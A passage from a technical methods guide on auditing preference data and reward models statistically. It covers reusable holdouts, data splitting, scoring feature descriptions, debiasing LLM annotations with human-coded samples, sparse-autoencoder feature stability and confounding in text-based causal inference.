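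Dwork and colleagues tested holdout reuse on data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, using 10,000 data points for training and another 10,000 as the holdout. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50%, but its accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63% because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 attributes were truly correlated with the labels.

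Thresholdout's threshold is a serious problem for an audit. To test a feature, the auditor could score each pair 1 if the response with the feature wins, 0 if it loses, and 0.5 if the pair is uninformative. In the constructed example, 90% of pairs are uninformative, so an excess win rate of 5 points among the informative pairs moves the average by only half a point. The experiment's threshold was 4 points, which corresponds to an excess of 40 points. Thresholdout would therefore return the training estimate for almost every feature, even when the effect is false.

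The formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. By the theorem's formula, answering 200 queries to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten corrections, takes about 60 million holdout pairs. Dwork and colleagues' experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives other confidence bounds for Thresholdout, but the error still includes the threshold. The method is a poor fit for an auditor with too few pairs to split, and is better suited to a large shared dataset that people query for years.

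### Scoring fresh responses

An auditor who asks what a reward model prefers can use all 20,000 existing pairs for discovery, then generate new responses to new prompts and have the reward model score them. The cost is mostly computing because no person has to judge the responses, whereas human labels cost money for every additional judgement.

The auditor can also apply the codebook before scoring and keep only the informative pairs. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the coding depends only on the texts, not the scores. With 10,000 informative pairs for each feature, the standard error falls to 0.5 points. A feature with a true excess of 2 points would then pass a Bonferroni test of ten features about 88% of the time, compared with about 6% on one half of the original data. If the auditor finds a fault in the codebook while coding the new responses, they can revise it and test it on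 another batch.

When new data are easy to generate, it is easier to cheat, even by accident. An auditor who keeps generating batches until a feature passes is running a new test each time, so the auditor should fix the size and number of batches beforehand. Publicly committing to a plan may not be enough. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that ordinary preregistration can't protect a study that uses a released language model, because the researcher can run and revise the analysis at any time. An auditor with access to a reward model could likewise try out the features before registering them. Having someone else choose the new prompts after the auditor has registered the codebook would help.

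The fresh responses, like any estimation set, must be representative of the responses the auditor wants to draw conclusions about, so they may need to come from several language models.

An auditor can save human labels for estimation by discovering features from a reward model's scores on newly generated responses. The auditor can then test those features on every human-labeled pair, provided the reward model didn't train on those pairs. Because the scores don't reveal what people prefer, this search will miss anything that matters to people but doesn't affect the scores. If the auditor buys new human labels, they can again reduce the cost by using the codebook to skip uninformative pairs. If ten features each occur independently in 10% of pairs, about 35% of new pairs would be uninformative about all ten and wouldn't need labels.

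### Which remedy fits which situation

| Situation | Remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The features and codebooks were fixed without the labels | Test every feature on all the data, with a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction | The auditor must count every feature and codebook version tested |
| A person, or a language model with no complete log, used the labels to find features | Split the data | Small effects are easy to miss |
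| An automated method used the labels, and an even split would leave too few pairs | Cross-fitting, with features matched before anyone sees their effects | Folds may find different features |
| A simple written rule chose the feature, and it won clearly | Selective inference | Very weak when the runner-up is close |
| Several people voted independently on each pair | Data thinning | Covers new votes on the same pairs, not new pairs |
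| Many analysts will query one very large dataset | Reusable holdout | Can't resolve effects smaller than its threshold |
| The question is what the reward model prefers | Discover on all existing pairs, then score fresh responses | Doesn't show what people prefer |
| The question is what people prefer, and human labels are scarce | Discover with a reward model's scores on other responses, then estimate with all the human labels | Misses features that the reward model ignores |

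## Checking that a feature's description matches what it measures

A data split can show that an effect is real, but not that the auditor has described the feature correctly. The effect is estimated from the numbers the codebook produces, so it applies to whatever those numbers measure, even if that differs from the description.

Suppose the codebook for waiting times in the constructed example searches for a number followed by "minutes", "hours" or "days". In 400 of its 2,000 informative pairs, the match is a real waiting time, and the response containing it wins 200 times. In the other 1,600 pairs, the match is some other duration, such as a journey time in a travel plan, and the response containing it wins 900 times. The total is 1,100 wins out of 2,000, an excess win rate of 5 points. A random split gives each half about the same mix of the two kinds of pair, so the +5 replicates. The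 auditor then reports that people prefer responses with waiting times, although people in this example don't care about them.

This mistake is easy to catch by reading the matches. In a random sample of 20, about 16 wouldn't be waiting times. It is harder to catch when the codebook is a neural network or a language model.

### Topic names that failed in an immigration experiment

Egami and colleagues ran into this problem in a survey experiment. Respondents read about a 28-year-old man who had entered the United States illegally. In one version he had never been in prison, while in the other he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and had already been deported once. Respondents said whether he should go to prison and explained why in their own words.

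The researchers began with answers from a telephone survey in 2000, in which only people who opposed prison had to explain themselves. In 2017 they ran a second experiment online with 1,299 respondents, all of whom gave reasons. They fitted a topic model to half of the answers and named the topics using three categories they had chosen in advance: prison, deport and allow to stay. When they applied the model to the other half, they found that some of the names were inaccurate and that the answers suggested categories they had not thought of.

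Renaming the topics would not have changed the estimates, because the model would have assigned the same numbers to the same answers. But readers care about the claims based on the names, such as that a criminal record makes people favour deportation. If the researchers had renamed the topics after reading the test answers, they would have used the same answers both to form those claims and to support them. They therefore ran a third experiment, with 1,094 new respondents. Two members of the team independently named the topics using only the training half, then compared names and agreed on a final set.

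The third experiment had 11 topics, with more specific names such as "Depends on the circumstances" and "Deport because of money". Respondents who read about the criminal record wrote more about maximal punishment and deportation. The others wrote more often that the man should be able to stay or that the punishment should depend on the circumstances. Egami and colleagues published the data from all three experiments but did not report results from the second because its topic names were poor.

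They also distinguish a concept, which can apply in many settings, from a codebook, which is tied to one collection of texts. Measuring right-wing populism takes different rules in American editorials than in British ones, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing in both. They advise comparing the direction of effects across collections, but not the size. The same caution applies to the results of Movva and colleagues, because they train a separate autoencoder on each preference dataset. Their results support the claim that LMArena voters dislike refusals while HH-RLHF annotators dislike compliance with violent or illegal requests, but not the claim that one preference is twice as strong as the other.

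### Scoring a description against the feature's values

To calculate a description's fidelity, Movva and colleagues take 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active and show a language model the description and the two responses. The model answers +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these annotations and the feature's own values:

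$$\text{fidelity}(d) = \text{corr}\big(z_i,\ a_i(d)\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 300$$

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the feature's value in pair i, and a<sub>i</sub>(d) is the model's annotation using description d.

The method uses the same annotations to choose the best of five descriptions and to test whether its fidelity is significant, so the winning score is slightly too high. A worthless description's score averages zero, with a standard error of about 1/√300, or 0.058. The best of five independent scores averages 1.16 standard errors above zero, or about 0.07. Most worthless descriptions still fail, because a score must reach about 0.18 to be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 32 features. However, picking the best of five raises the chance that at least one of 32 worthless descriptions passes from about 5% to about 12%. An auditor can remove this bias by scoring the winner on another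 300 pairs.

A more serious problem is that a description can pass without being accurate. At the threshold correlation of 0.18, the annotations account for about 3% of the variation in the feature's values. The average fidelity over all the features was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11%, and on average 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset passed. These percentages slightly understate the descriptions' accuracy, because annotations with only three possible values can't match a continuous feature perfectly. But the threshold also falls as the number of annotations grows, so with 3,000 pairs instead of 300, a correlation of 0.06 would pass. It makes more sense to set a minimum fidelity in advance and publish each feature's score beside its effect. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

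Fidelity also leaves out every pair in which the feature's value is zero. Suppose a feature described as "refuses the request" is active for long refusals with moral explanations but not for "Sorry, I can't help with that." Fidelity could still be high, because the description fits every pair that was scored. The auditor would then report an effect of refusals in general, when the estimate covers only the long ones. To check for this, the auditor can have the language model annotate a few hundred pairs in which the feature is inactive and count how often the description fits.

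### Comparing descriptions with annotators' own reasons

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations, which provide a check that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The match rates mentioned earlier, 60.4% for a pair's four active features and 33.3% for four random inactive ones, look high because each set has four chances to match. If the matches were independent, each active feature would match about 21% of the time and each random inactive one about 10%.

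The gap is weak evidence for any particular description. The number of matches per feature ranged from 32 to 866 out of 5,000. A description that is only roughly right would also win the comparison, because a random inactive feature usually concerns something that doesn't distinguish the two responses at all. To tell whether "uses a list" is a better description than "is well organised", the auditor would have to compare the two on pairs where they disagree.

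In one published mismatch, a response outlined a plot for a 20-minute story and gave each part a number of minutes. Its strongest feature had the description "centers the response around time and time management", but the annotator said they chose the response because it was the most structured. The description may be wrong and the feature may partly measure structure, or the description may be right and the annotator cared about something else. We can't tell which from the annotator's explanation. People are also often poor at explaining their choices, as Movva and colleagues point out, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily count against a description.

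Versions of GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, scored their fidelity and judged whether they matched annotators' explanations. If these models misapply a word such as "sycophantic" in the same way, all three steps could contain the same mistake. Having people read even 50 pairs per feature would be a useful independent check.

### How annotation errors change an effect

In many audits, a language model produces the feature labels as well as checking them. It reads a description such as "gives clear instructions" and decides which response fits, so any errors it makes directly affect the effect estimate.

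Suppose exactly one response in each of 2,000 pairs gives clear instructions, and that this has no effect on preference, so the response wins 1,000 times. The language model picks the right response in 90% of pairs. It can't see the labels, but it tends to give credit for clear instructions to whichever response is better overall, and that response usually wins:

| Constructed example | Model picks the right response | Model picks the wrong response |
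|---|---|---|
| The response with clear instructions won | 980 | 20 |
| The response with clear instructions lost | 820 | 180 |

If the right response lost its pair and the model picks the other one by mistake, it has picked the winner. The auditor therefore counts 980 + 180 = 1,160 wins, an excess win rate of +8 points. This excess is about seven standard errors from zero, and it would appear again in new pairs, however many the auditor tested, because the model would keep making the same kind of error.

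If the model had instead made its errors at random, with 100 in each row, the auditor would have counted 1,000 wins and correctly found no effect. Random errors only shrink real effects, so at a 10% error rate, a true excess of 5 points would be measured as 4.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which an AI system reads 10,000 patient records for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their regression. An annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with nearly 94% accuracy gave less accurate estimates. The side effects missed by the first were mostly in patients who took the drug, and its estimate was 0.37. Those missed by the second were mostly in the comparison group, and its estimate was 1.43.

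The same kind of problem appears in real data. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. Eight language models graded the same essays, and their scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. Scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, but gave only a modest effect. The effect closest to the human estimate came from Gemma-3-27B, whose scores had a correlation of 0.65. Fidelity scores are also correlations, so two codebooks with the same fidelity can give quite different effects, depending on whether their errors are related to which response wins.

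The choice of prompt matters as well as the choice of model. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and missed effects were more common than false ones. A researcher who chose among the models and a few reworded prompts could have found a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the p-value was to 0.05, and model performance explained much less than the nature of the task did. Today's models probably make fewer errors, but an auditor looking for small biases will still have many results near the threshold.

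If researchers try out prompts only on the discovery set, as they would other versions of a codebook, choosing a prompt that did well by chance won't bias the final estimate. This does not correct the chosen prompt's errors.

### Correcting the errors with a human-coded sample

If people carefully code a random sample of the pairs, the auditor can measure how far the language model's errors shift the effect and subtract the shift. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a simple version, which they call Predict-Then-Debias:

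$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{\gamma}_{\text{rest}} + \left(\hat{\theta}_{\text{sample}} - \hat{\gamma}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

The two γ terms are estimates from the language model's codes, one in the human-coded sample and one in the rest of the data. The term θ<sub>sample</sub> is the estimate from the human codes.

Suppose people code 400 of the 2,000 pairs in the constructed example. The language model's codes give an excess of +8.0 points in the other 1,600. In the 400 pairs that people coded, the human codes give +0.5 and the language model's give +9.0. The corrected estimate is 8.0 + (0.5 − 9.0) = −0.5 points, close to the true value of zero.

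The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 from the 400 human-coded pairs alone. A tuned version, which gives the language model's codes less weight when they track the human codes less closely, lowers it to about 1.7. If people had coded all 2,000 pairs, it would be 1.1, so the language model's codes for the other 1,600 pairs help, but less than human codes would.

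The example is simpler than a real audit because the language model was told that exactly one response had the feature. In practice, it will also miss the feature in some pairs and wrongly label them uninformative. People would not find these errors if they coded only the pairs labeled informative. A simple random sample would waste much of their effort, since 90% of pairs really are uninformative. The auditor could instead have them code 300 of the 2,000 pairs labeled informative and 300 of the other 18,000. Each pair in the first sample then counts for about 6.7 pairs and each in the second for 60. Kluger and colleagues extend their method to weighted samples like this one.

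Two related methods have become common in social science. Prediction-powered inference, in its simplest form, subtracts the average error in the human-coded sample from the average of the language model's codes. Design-based supervised learning corrects each text's code instead. If people code 10% of texts, and the model predicts 0.7 for a text that a person codes as 1, the corrected value is 0.7 + (1 − 0.7)/0.1 = 3.7. That value makes no sense for a single text, but it makes up for similar errors in the texts that nobody checked, so the average comes out right. Both methods need a random human sample and are easiest to use when the coded variable is the outcome. In preference data it is the predictor. One extension of prediction-powered inference can lose its guarantees in that case, as Kluger and colleagues note, and their own method suits an audit better.

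In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human annotations alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine annotations. But with 100 informative pairs, an excess win rate has a standard error of 5 points, so a test would miss a true effect of 5 points about 83% of the time. No correction is clearly best. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning could improve on expert annotations alone, but design-based supervised learning did worse than those annotations on one misinformation dataset.

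Human coders make mistakes too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose that two people code every text in the human sample and an expert then reviews a random part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the human codes, then uses the corrected codes to correct the language model. The expert can concentrate on texts where the coders disagree but has to review some where they agree, because both may be wrong. In their experiments, the method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the texts the expert had reviewed.

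None of these corrections can repair a vague description. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four established codebooks for protests. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another has no minimum size and includes violence. If people and a language model both work only from the word "protest", the correction will make the model agree with whatever the people took the word to mean. "Flatters the user" is also vague, because it doesn't specify whether to count "Great question!" or praise for a plan that really is good. Human coders tend to ask about such cases, which forces the auditor to decide, but a language model will usually label them without asking. The auditor may then never find out that the definition was incomplete.

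### Would another training run find the same feature?

Autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the internal activations of language models, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the matching feature in the other autoencoder. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on a smaller language model.

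A feature with a good description may not reappear in another autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active, but the feature's match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10. The paper also cites earlier work that got plausible descriptions from networks with random weights.

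Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. The unstable ones mostly responded to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the autoencoder's reconstructions or the language model's predictions. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided that region differently.

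This suggests that an unstable feature may be one arbitrary way of dividing up a real difference between responses. Its estimated effect can still be valid for its own codebook, but an auditor can't treat the list of features as complete, or conclude that annotators don't care about something just because no feature for it turned up.

Feature stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at a time, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted quite well which features were stable (AUC 0.869), so an auditor who can't do many runs may still get some warning of unstable features.

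The autoencoders of Movva and colleagues are much smaller, with 32 features and about four active at a time. Their features should therefore be more consistent between training runs, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller autoencoders. Movva and colleagues trained two on HH-RLHF with different starting weights and report that a random feature in one generally had a very similar counterpart in the other. But they give five example pairs and no overall rate, and they matched features by the wording of their descriptions. One pair matches "questions the user's intentions and motives instead of addressing the request" with a feature about asking questions or expressing confusion. These could affect preferences differently, since someone could easily resent having their motives questioned but not mind a response that expresses confusion. Running both autoencoders on the same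 response pairs and correlating the features' values would be more convincing. This doesn't need any labels, so an auditor can do it on the discovery set without weakening later statistical tests.

### Checklist for opening the estimation set

Before opening it:

- Write a definition of each feature that settles the borderline cases, and have two people apply it independently to the same responses.
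- Read pairs from the whole range of the feature's values, including zero.
- Choose between candidate descriptions on one batch of annotations, score the winner on another, and set the minimum score in advance.
- Retrain any autoencoder from several random starts and record which features return.
- Fix the version, prompt and settings of any language model that codes responses.
- Decide how many pairs people will code, how to sample them and which correction to use.

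After opening the responses, but before looking at the labels:

- Apply the codebook and score each description again on the new responses.
- Have people code the planned random sample without seeing the labels or the language model's codes.
- If a description no longer fits, withdraw the claim or move to a reserve portion of the data. Don't rename the feature and carry on.

After estimating the effects:

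- Publish the estimates with and without the correction, along with each feature's definition, fidelity and stability.
- If the results suggest a better description, treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new data.

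## Why an effect that holds on new data may still be confounded

Suppose headings have no effect on preference in the constructed example, but people like longer responses, so the longer response in a pair wins 62% of the time. The codebook identifies headings without error. In the 2,000 pairs where only one response has headings, that response is also the longer one 80% of the time:

| Constructed example | Pairs | Wins for the response with headings | Win rate |
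|---|---|---|---|
| The response with headings is longer | 1,600 | 992 | 62% |
| The response with headings is shorter | 400 | 152 | 38% |
| All pairs | 2,000 | 1,144 | 57.2% |

Responses with headings have an excess win rate of 7.2 points, even though the true effect of headings is zero. If the auditor splits the data in half and tests ten features, headings will still pass on the estimation half about 96% of the time. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't bring the estimate closer to zero. With 1,000 informative pairs, a 95% confidence interval would typically run from 4.1 to 10.3 points, and with 100,000 it would run from 6.9 to 7.5.

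Responses with headings really do win 57.2% of the time in this population, so the auditor hasn't overfitted. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that adding headings makes a response more likely to win. Length is a confounding feature, because it occurs with headings and itself affects preference.

An auditor who thinks of length can easily correct for it in this example. The longer response wins 62% of the time whether or not it has the headings. Averaging the first two win rates with equal weight, as if headings were just as likely to appear in the shorter response, gives 50%, which means headings have no effect. Confounding features that nobody has thought of are much harder to correct for.

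### Why randomly assigning texts is not enough

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), Fong and Grimmer work out when an experiment with texts reveals the effect of one feature in them. The usual experiment assigns texts to readers at random, which makes the readers of different texts comparable. But the features aren't randomly assigned to the texts. People who write about one thing tend to write about certain other things too, and randomizing the readers doesn't remove these associations.

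Let Z be the measured feature, which is 1 if the codebook finds it in a text and 0 otherwise. Let B stand for all the unmeasured features that affect readers. Y(z, b) is a reader's response to a text with Z = z and B = b. Fong and Grimmer define the effect of the feature as

$$\text{effect} = \sum_b \big(E[Y(1,b)] - E[Y(0,b)]\big)\Pr(B=b)$$

This compares texts that have the same unmeasured features and differ only in Z, then averages over the unmeasured features as they occur in the texts. The difference in means between texts with and without the feature equals this effect under four conditions:

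- Each reader's response depends only on the text that this reader sees.
- Which text a reader sees is unrelated to how the reader would respond to it.
- Z and B together account for everything in a text that affects the average response, and every value of B occurs both with and without the feature.
- Either Z and B are independent, or B has no effect on the average response.

An experimenter can arrange the first two. Nobody can fully test the third, but Fong and Grimmer consider it plausible that such a set of features exists. The fourth resembles ordinary regression's assumption that no important variable is missing, and random assignment does nothing to make it true.

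The core of the proof is short. Write m(z, b) for the average of Y(z, b). The difference in means is

$$\sum_b m(1,b)\Pr(b \mid Z=1) - \sum_b m(0,b)\Pr(b \mid Z=0)$$

If Z and B are independent, both conditional probabilities equal Pr(b), and the expression becomes the effect defined above. If B doesn't affect the response, m(1, b) and m(0, b) don't vary with b. Because the probabilities sum to one, both expressions then reduce to the same difference.

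When neither alternative holds, subtracting the effect from the difference in means gives the bias. For a single confounding feature that a text either has or lacks, it simplifies to

$$\text{bias} = (p_1 - p_0)\,\big[(1-\pi)\,\delta_1 + \pi\,\delta_0\big]$$

Here π is the share of texts with the measured feature. The confounding feature occurs in a share p₁ of those texts and a share p₀ of the rest, and its effect is δ₁ when the measured feature is present and δ₀ when it is absent. The bias is the difference in how often the confounding feature occurs, p₁ − p₀, multiplied by a weighted average of δ₁ and δ₀, so there is no bias if either the difference or the average is zero.

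Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for negative campaign advertisements and voter turnout. Of all the advertisements, 40% are negative. The confounding feature is a focus on policy, which appears in 25% of the negative advertisements and two thirds of the others. It raises turnout by 4 points in negative advertisements and by 10 points in the others. The bias is (0.25 − 0.667) × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10), or about −2.7 points. The true effect of negative advertising is −8 points, but the difference in means is −10.7, even though each voter sees an advertisement chosen at random.

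The fourth condition can't hold for every definable property. For example, a property could match the presence of headings in 80% of texts and be switched in the other 20%. This property correlates with headings, so it will seem to affect preference whenever headings do. Researchers therefore have to consider features that are conceptually distinct from the one they are studying.

Splitting the data, which solves the separate problem of an unstable codebook, doesn't stop the feature from occurring together with others.

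### The conditions for pairs of responses

In a preference pair, Z records which response has the feature, and B becomes the set of other differences between the two responses. If the dataset lists the responses in random order, the excess win rate measures the feature's effect when at least one of these is true:

- The other differences favour the response with the feature as often, and as strongly, as they favour its rival.
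- The other differences don't affect the label on average.

One advantage of pairs over single texts is that both responses answer the same prompt, so a difficult or unpleasant prompt doesn't by itself favour either. The prompt can still change the size, or even the direction, of a feature's effect.

Suppose one response in each informative pair has the advantage on some confounding feature, such as being longer. The response with the measured feature has this advantage in a share q of the pairs, and whichever response has the advantage wins a share w. If the measured feature has no effect, it will show a false excess win rate of

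$$(2q - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For headings, q is 0.8 and w is 0.62, so the false excess is 0.6 × 0.12, or 7.2 points. A confounding feature can't produce a false excess larger than its own excess, so weak preferences can't account for strong ones unless many of them have effects in the same direction.

Adjusting for length also requires pairs in which the response with headings is the shorter one. With 400 such pairs among the 2,000 headings pairs, the length-adjusted estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With only 40, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and with none, no amount of data could separate the effect of headings from that of length.

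If the auditor uses a reward model's labels, the first two of Fong and Grimmer's conditions hold almost automatically, because the same model scores every response separately. The confounding remains because it comes from the texts. With human labels, the second condition is less certain, because annotators who start their own conversations influence which responses they see.

### Measuring a suspected confounding feature

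Unlike most observational data, text data contain every confounding feature somewhere in the text. An auditor who thinks of one can therefore write a codebook for it, even after collecting the labels. Fong and Grimmer advise starting with features that are common and likely to affect the outcome, because these can cause the most bias.

They also advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature. A worked example makes a response longer, so an estimate that holds length fixed leaves out any benefit or harm from the extra words. Headings themselves add only a few words, so adjusting for length leaves out little of their effect.

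Fong and Grimmer recommend using many different texts for each condition so that researchers can adjust for other features later. If an experiment compares only two texts and they differ in two ways, no statistical adjustment can show which difference mattered. Fong and Grimmer examined 51 articles with text experiments from two leading political science journals. By their percentages, about 47 used a single text per condition, and in about 29 another feature could have explained the result.

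In their own experiment, Fong and Grimmer tested whether reminding Americans of a US legal commitment to Hong Kong increased support for protesters there. Each person read a text with two or three arguments. Fong and Grimmer wrote 100 versions of the commitment argument and also varied the other arguments, so there were 555,660 possible texts. People rated on a 100-point scale how much they agreed that the United States should help. The commitment argument raised agreement by 5.2 points among 1,983 people in 2019 and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in 2020.

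A critic could object that many of the texts mentioned dates around 1990, which might have made the commitment seem long-standing. Fong and Grimmer checked this in three steps:

1. They tested whether dates went with the commitment argument, and found a clear association in both experiments.
2. They tested whether dates went with support for the protesters. The association was 2.3 points in the first experiment, with a standard error of 1.2, and 1.3 points in the second.
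3. They added dates to the regression. The effects of the commitment argument fell slightly, from 5.2 to 4.7 and from 2.7 to 2.5.

The 2.3-point effect is reported as significant, but it is 1.85 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Adjusting for dates was still sensible, because a weak result in the second step doesn't rule out confounding by dates.

In a second study, Fong and Grimmer had no control over the texts. They discovered five features in two thirds of a collection of Donald Trump's 2017 tweets and estimated the effects on the rest, using ratings from −200 to 200. Republicans rated tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton 18.9 points lower. But these tweets were also 27 percentage points less likely to have a positive tone, and a positive tone raised Republicans' ratings by 13.5 points. Multiplying 0.27 by 13.5 gives a bias of 3.6 points, and the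 estimated drop shrank from 18.9 to 15.3 points when Fong and Grimmer adjusted for tone.

The same multiplication works for independents but not for Democrats, for whom it gives an adjusted estimate of −38.8. The paper reports −33.8, which is probably a misprint. A more basic objection to the adjustment is that tone could be part of what makes a tweet an attack, just as Fong and Grimmer elsewhere treat the tone of a negative advertisement as part of its negativity. In that case the adjusted and unadjusted figures measure different effects, and neither is simply a corrected version of the other.

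Even an unconfounded effect depends on the texts in the study. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) analyzed a Hong Kong protest experiment and found that a feature's effect depended critically on its position in the text.

### Do annotators dislike sustainability?

The 34-point fall in win rate that Movva and colleagues found for sustainability in Community Alignment may come from irrelevance to the prompt, which their regression didn't adjust for. The formula for pairs gives a rough idea of how strong this confounding would have to be to produce the whole excess of −17 points:

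| Share of pairs in which the sustainability response is less relevant | Win rate that the more relevant response would need |
|---|---|
| 60% | Impossible |
| 70% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 71% |

Irrelevance can fully explain the effect only if the sustainability response is less relevant in at least 67% of pairs. An auditor could check this by having people judge relevance in a few hundred pairs without seeing the labels.

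Other features probably explain less. Annotators in the same dataset preferred responses that emphasised actionable steps, with a change of +17 points, or an excess of about 8.5. Even if the sustainability response always had fewer actionable steps than the other response, this would account for only half of the result. The real contribution is probably far smaller, since actionable steps distinguish the two responses in only 15% of the data.

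Whether to adjust for relevance depends on what the auditor wants to know. Adding a paragraph about the environmental impact of web hosting to an answer to a beginner's question about websites makes the answer less relevant. If the auditor wants to know the effect of adding that paragraph, the loss of relevance is part of the effect. But to show that annotators dislike sustainability itself, the auditor needs to compare equally relevant responses.

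One way to check for confounding is to separate the prompts by topic. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of the informative pairs come from prompts about the environment, where emphasising sustainability has an excess win rate of +10 points, and that the excess win rate is −20 points in the other 90%. The average is −17 points, which matches the approximate figure from Community Alignment, but it would have the wrong sign for any dataset of environmental questions.

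Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't be sure their features causally affect human preference, and add that a model can learn from features that don't. In the headings example, a reward model might pick up headings more easily than length. If headings were the only cue it learned, it would add about 0.29 to the score of a response that had them, which by the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the observed win rate of 57.2%. Headings would then affect the reward model's score even though they had no effect on people's preferences.

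### Adjusting for the whole text

Auditors can't list every confounding feature, and trying to adjust for all of them at once by comparing responses with similar embeddings can also remove the difference they want to study. An embedding that represents length, tone and topic will probably represent headings too. Responses with nearly identical embeddings will then either all have headings or all lack them, so auditors can't compare responses with headings to similar ones without.

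The propensity score is the probability that a text has the feature, given the information used for adjustment. A score of 0.5 means that similar texts with and without the feature are equally common. Adjustment requires overlap, meaning that the score is never 0 or 1. But if the auditor adjusts for the complete text, the score is always 0 or 1, because the codebook determines the feature from the text.

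Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove how quickly overlap disappears. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the feature from the representation. For any margin α below one half,

$$\Pr(\alpha \le \text{propensity score} \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

This is because even the best classifier has at least a probability α of misclassifying each text in this range. If a classifier detects headings from an embedding with 99% accuracy, then R is at most 0.01, and no more than 10% of the texts can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An auditor can run this check before using any preference labels.

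A confounding feature has to affect the outcome, so the auditor only needs to adjust for information in the text that helps predict the outcome. Gui and Veitch (2022) use this idea. They train BERT, an older language model, to predict both the outcome and the feature. They reduce each text to two numbers, the predicted outcome with the feature and the predicted outcome without it, and estimate the propensity score from these.

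### Using a language model's own representation

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object that training a representation to predict the feature encourages it to encode the feature, which destroys overlap. Their method separates the two tasks:

1. An open-weight language model writes the texts, or repeats existing ones word for word. Its settings must make the output deterministic.
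2. The researcher records the model's internal representation of each text. For Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, this can be the 4,096 numbers for the last token.
3. A neural network compresses this representation into a "deconfounder", using only how well it predicts the outcome. Separate parts of the network make predictions for texts with and without the feature.
4. On other data, the researcher estimates the propensity score from the deconfounder.
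5. The researcher combines the two kinds of estimate, with cross-fitting.

The last step averages the following quantity over the texts:

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 + \frac{Z(Y-\mu_1)}{\pi} - \frac{(1-Z)(Y-\mu_0)}{1-\pi}$$

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without the feature, and π is now the text's propensity score. The fractions correct the predictions using the observed outcomes. Overlap matters because extreme propensity scores can make these corrections very large. If a text has the feature but a propensity score of 0.01, the formula multiplies its prediction error by 100.

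Imai and Nakamura prove that a suitable deconfounder exists and that adjusting for any such deconfounder identifies the effect. Their main assumption is separability, which means that someone could change the feature without changing the confounding features. Their *Supplementary Materials* (2026) give two examples. Separability holds if the feature is a male pronoun and the confounding feature is a mention of a lawyer or doctor, because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer". It fails if the feature is the title "Mr." and the confounding feature is a male pronoun, because changing "Mr." to "Mrs." in "Mr. Zhou said he would pay" also changes the pronoun.

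An auditor can separate the effect of headings from the effect of length, because a writer can put headings in a short response. But the auditor can't estimate the effect of a refusal while holding constant how much of the requested information the response gives, because refusing a request means not providing that information.

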